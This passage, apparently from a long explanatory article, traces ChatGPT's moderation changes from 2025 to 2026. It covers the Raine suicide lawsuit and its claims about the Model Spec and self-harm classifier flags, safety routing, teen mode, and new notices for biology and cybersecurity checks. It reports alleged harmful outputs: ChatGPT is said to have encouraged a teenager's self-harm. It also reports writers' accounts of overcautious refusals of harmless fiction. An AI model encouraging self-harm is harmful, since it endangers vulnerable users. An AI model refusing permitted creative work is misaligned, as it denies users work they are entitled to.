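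It is also unclear how much disclaimers protect people. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers. Between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion after the answers with disclaimers, compared with 41% to 88% after those without. The answers differed in other ways too, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, but it doesn't suggest a large one.

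These findings apply only partly to the orange warnings. Unlike a medical disclaimer, which warns that the chatbot may be wrong, an orange warning told users that they may have broken a rule and implied nothing about the answer's accuracy. Removing it therefore shouldn't make people trust bad medical advice more. The disclaimers were also part of the model's text, and most of OpenAI's had disappeared by November 2024, three months before the orange boxes did. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the developer interface, which doesn't show the boxes, so they couldn't have measured the February change.

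Pataranutaporn's point about usage applies better to the orange warnings. Both kinds of message interrupt people and make them a little less comfortable, so a company that wants people to use its product more has a reason to remove both.

Unlike a disclaimer, the orange warning could give users notice before OpenAI restricted their accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings among its enforcement actions, alongside account restrictions, and describes them as informing users about potential violations and their consequences. If the classifier keeps flagging messages but the box no longer appears, users may get less notice. For the person whose harmless journal entries had led to threatening emails, that could be worse than an annoying box. How much notice people lost depends on which warnings OpenAI kept, and it didn't publish a list.

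## What happened to ChatGPT's warnings and restrictions after February 2025

The warnings never disappeared completely. OpenAI said at the time of the removal that they would still appear in certain cases, and its help page about problematic content still listed them in June 2026. The same page offers people an appeal if OpenAI restricts custom versions of ChatGPT they have built, but lists none for people who get a warning in an ordinary chat.

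It is less clear when users last saw ChatGPT delete its replies. In the forum thread *Content may violate usage*, a user complained that ChatGPT would often write a reply to a simple request, such as an email about a survey deadline, then delete it and show a policy message. The user had started taking quick screenshots to save the text. The user was describing a block, not an orange warning. The undated thread has a lower number than one from October 2025, so it is probably older, but it could come from before or after the removal of the orange warnings.

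### The Raine lawsuit and the Spec's wording on self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two months after OpenAI published the new Model Spec. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for schoolwork and later as a confidant. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him dangerous information.

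Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers filed on 22 October 2025, accuses OpenAI of weakening its rules on self-harm twice. The lawyers compare three documents:

- **July 2022.** Internal guidelines told the chatbot to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".
- **May 2024.** The first Model Spec told it to give users space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation".
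- **February 2025.** The new Spec had a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm. A separate section, "Take extra care in risky situations", told the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

In *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME that the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. She also noted that the February Spec still contained the instruction that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The family's lawyers also quote this instruction but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

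The lawyers write that OpenAI removed self-harm from the disallowed list, while Ostrovsky describes the list as new in February 2025, with self-harm left off it. The difference matters because removing a topic from an existing list loosens a rule, while its absence from a new list may only mean that the rule is elsewhere in the document. The lawyers also say that OpenAI had already dropped the refusal rule in May 2024. If so, there was less left to remove in February. The rule about preventing imminent harm is labeled "Platform", so neither developers nor users could override it.

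If the chats went as the family alleges, ChatGPT was breaking the Spec. The lawyers' better argument is that this could easily happen, because the model had to stay in the conversation while avoiding making things worse, for months. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. Edelson PC also cites a later OpenAI test of how models handle requests for self-harm instructions, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts but 73.5% over several turns.

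The lawyers propose a fixed rule to end such conversations. This would leave less to the model's judgment, but the model also learns to refuse through training, so its refusals could degrade too. A block that depends on the classifier avoids that problem. But that block would cut off people like the user who kept a journal with ChatGPT, and some people in crisis might be worse off if the chatbot stopped replying.

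The timing is weak evidence that the February Spec caused the harm. The lawyers report that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. But they also say the first dangerous answers came in January, before OpenAI published the Spec. A worsening illness could have produced the same rise, and publishing the Spec didn't immediately change how ChatGPT behaved.

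### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

The lawyers credit the scores to OpenAI's system, but they don't say who ran the analysis or when. ChatGPT's internal classifier may have produced the scores during the chats, or someone may have run the transcripts through the public Moderation API afterwards. The difference matters a lot for a claim of intentional misconduct, because scores produced afterwards would show what OpenAI's technology could detect but not what information the company had at the time.

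More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or lower. Individually, many of them might have looked like the false positives that clinicians and novelists complained about. Twenty in a week from the same teenager are much stronger evidence than any one message, but a system can only detect this if it counts them together. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could analyze whole conversations and did not use this ability to protect Adam.

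They also cite OpenAI documentation for the claim that the API detects self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. High accuracy is easy to reach when self-harm is rare. Only 0.09% of the messages in OpenAI's random sample from before ChatGPT involved self-harm, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been correct on about 99.91% of them. The complaint also describes a serious miss, in which the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm.

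The lawyers never mention the orange warnings. They attack the Spec and design choices in GPT-4o, such as its memory and flattering tone. Two of their seven claims are for "failure to warn", but these concern warnings about emotional dependence on the chatbot and the limits of its safeguards. An orange box would have notified Adam that he might have broken a rule but would not have alerted anyone else, so keeping the boxes probably would not have protected him.

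### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI responded publicly in November with *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company expressed sympathy for the family and wrote that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It said its own court filing included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and by 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The post doesn't address the Spec's wording or the number of flags.

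On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raines' lawsuit be coordinated with 12 others against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side.

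By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The Raines' negligence claims should depend less on that distinction. No trial date or ruling on their allegations appears to be public, so the claims about the Spec and the classifier remain untested in court.

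### Safety routing and stricter filters

Meanwhile, OpenAI was making ChatGPT more cautious. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of what the company called safety routing (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, the system may route a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI designed to handle these topics with extra care. Routing happens message by message, and the switch is temporary.

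If someone discussing recipes with GPT-4o mentions feeling hopeless since a divorce, a more cautious model may write the next reply, and GPT-4o may return once the conversation goes back to recipes. This differs from a warning, a block or a refusal because the user gets a full answer from a model they didn't pick. The switch is also less noticeable than an orange box, since Turley said only that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

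Writers noticed other restrictions soon afterwards. In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, Ledrake dated the change to around 7 October and gave examples, including a character who thinks "I'm going to kill them!" OpenAI's researchers had used nearly the same sentence in 2022 to show how a classifier can miss context. Another writer had a character drum her fingers on the edge of a sink while waiting for coffee, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't continue with intimacy. When a third had a character pick a lock, ChatGPT declined to explain locks and had the character knock instead.

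The users blamed "filters", but in these two cases ChatGPT's replies gave reasons in its own words, which suggests refusals. Like the earlier complaints, the thread doesn't show how common the problem was. Ledrake asked for a mode for verified adults, filters that consider context, and an explanation whenever ChatGPT blocks something. The old warning hadn't provided an explanation either.

A week later, on 14 October, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases. He gave no data. The Raines' lawyers rejected both statements, arguing that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive and that GPT-4o was still fully available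 to minors.

Complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, according to The Decoder, and the main complaint was about routing. People who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 received replies marked as coming from another model, sometimes after venting about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons. Some said they had used ChatGPT to cope with stress or organize their thoughts, and that it was now harder to use. The Decoder cautioned that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while OpenAI designed the router for a much broader public, most of whom never pick a model.

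### The adult mode that didn't arrive

Altman's post also promised that verified adults would get erotica in December 2025. OpenAI told Nolan that this was part of its plan to build on the latest Model Spec, so this change is explicitly linked to the Spec, unlike the removal of the orange warnings. The company was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18. Anyone whose age it couldn't confidently confirm would get the version for minors until they proved they were adults. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust the age checks. Altman replied to his critics that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

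OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from those three groups, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI itself gave milder reasons. It wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. OpenAI may have had all of these reasons.

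In September 2026, more than a year and a half after the February 2025 Spec, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica found that the "grown-up mode" of the early headlines still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI did go ahead with restrictions for minors, introducing parental controls in September 2025. The Raines' lawyers called the controls superficial because parents had to find them and turn them on, and claimed that they didn't alert parents when a child discussed suicide. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that parents do receive safety notifications through the controls. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. Unlike the orange warnings,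 both kinds of alert go to someone else who might be able to help.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company would try to enroll all young users automatically. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot doesn't use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) listed tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. OpenAI also extended its parental alerts to cover eating disorders, though parents get only limited information and can't read the chats.

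The teen version of ChatGPT includes a setting that adults can also choose to use. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, in a copy from November 2026, describes the setting as making the chatbot more cautious about gore, risky challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and unhealthy dieting. It is on by default for teenagers, and only a parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off. The setting reduces unwanted content more directly than the orange warning did, because it affects the answer itself.

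Elgan thinks the launch amounts to an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. He has a point about the features that simulate affection, because adults may also become dependent on them. Extending the limits on violence and roleplay to everyone is harder, because it would bring back the problems that Ledrake and others described.

Sorting users by age also creates false positives. Suppose 10 of every 100 users are under 18 (again, the numbers are invented). If the system correctly identifies 9 of them but mistakes 5% of the 90 adults for minors, it puts 4.5 adults in the teen version, where they make up a third of the users. Adults can leave by verifying their age, though they may have to hand over personal information. Users had no similar way to correct a mistaken orange warning.

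The teen version may also let through too much. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it, found failures in five key areas and judged it an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported from the same tests that some of the promised guardrails weren't working.

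### The check notices of 2026

By July 2026 ChatGPT had a new kind of notice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes automated checks that may run before a reply to some requests in those two fields and can delay it. The reply continues if the system finds that it can answer safely. Otherwise, the user may receive no reply. The checks also apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and to the API.

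| | Orange warning | Additional-check notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Any category the classifier covered, such as violence or self-harm | Some biology and cybersecurity requests |
| Timing | Beside a prompt or a finished reply | While the user waits for a reply |
| Effect on the answer | None | Delay, and possibly no answer |
| What it implies about the user | The content "may violate" OpenAI's policy | A notice alone doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation |
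| How to object | Feedback through the notice | Thumbs-down where available, or a report to support |

The new notice is worded more gently than the orange warning, but the user may have to wait for the answer or not get it at all. When an orange box wrongly flagged an explanation of how viruses spread, a biology student would have felt some discomfort but could ignore the box and keep reading. A false positive might now make the same student wait for a check and then get no explanation, even though OpenAI has not accused them of anything.

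Some users may also miss the reassurance, which is on the help page. That page doesn't reproduce the notice itself, and a user who never visits it might still take a delay or a missing reply as an accusation.

OpenAI now gives more practical advice than it did with the orange box. It suggests that users who don't get an answer narrow the request, focus it on defense or prevention, and leave out unnecessary details. Mowshowitz had complained that refusing suspicious wording teaches people to disguise what they want, and this advice carries some of that risk. The company tries to prevent this by adding that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it. A security researcher who needs the exploit details can't leave them out and would have to contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task.
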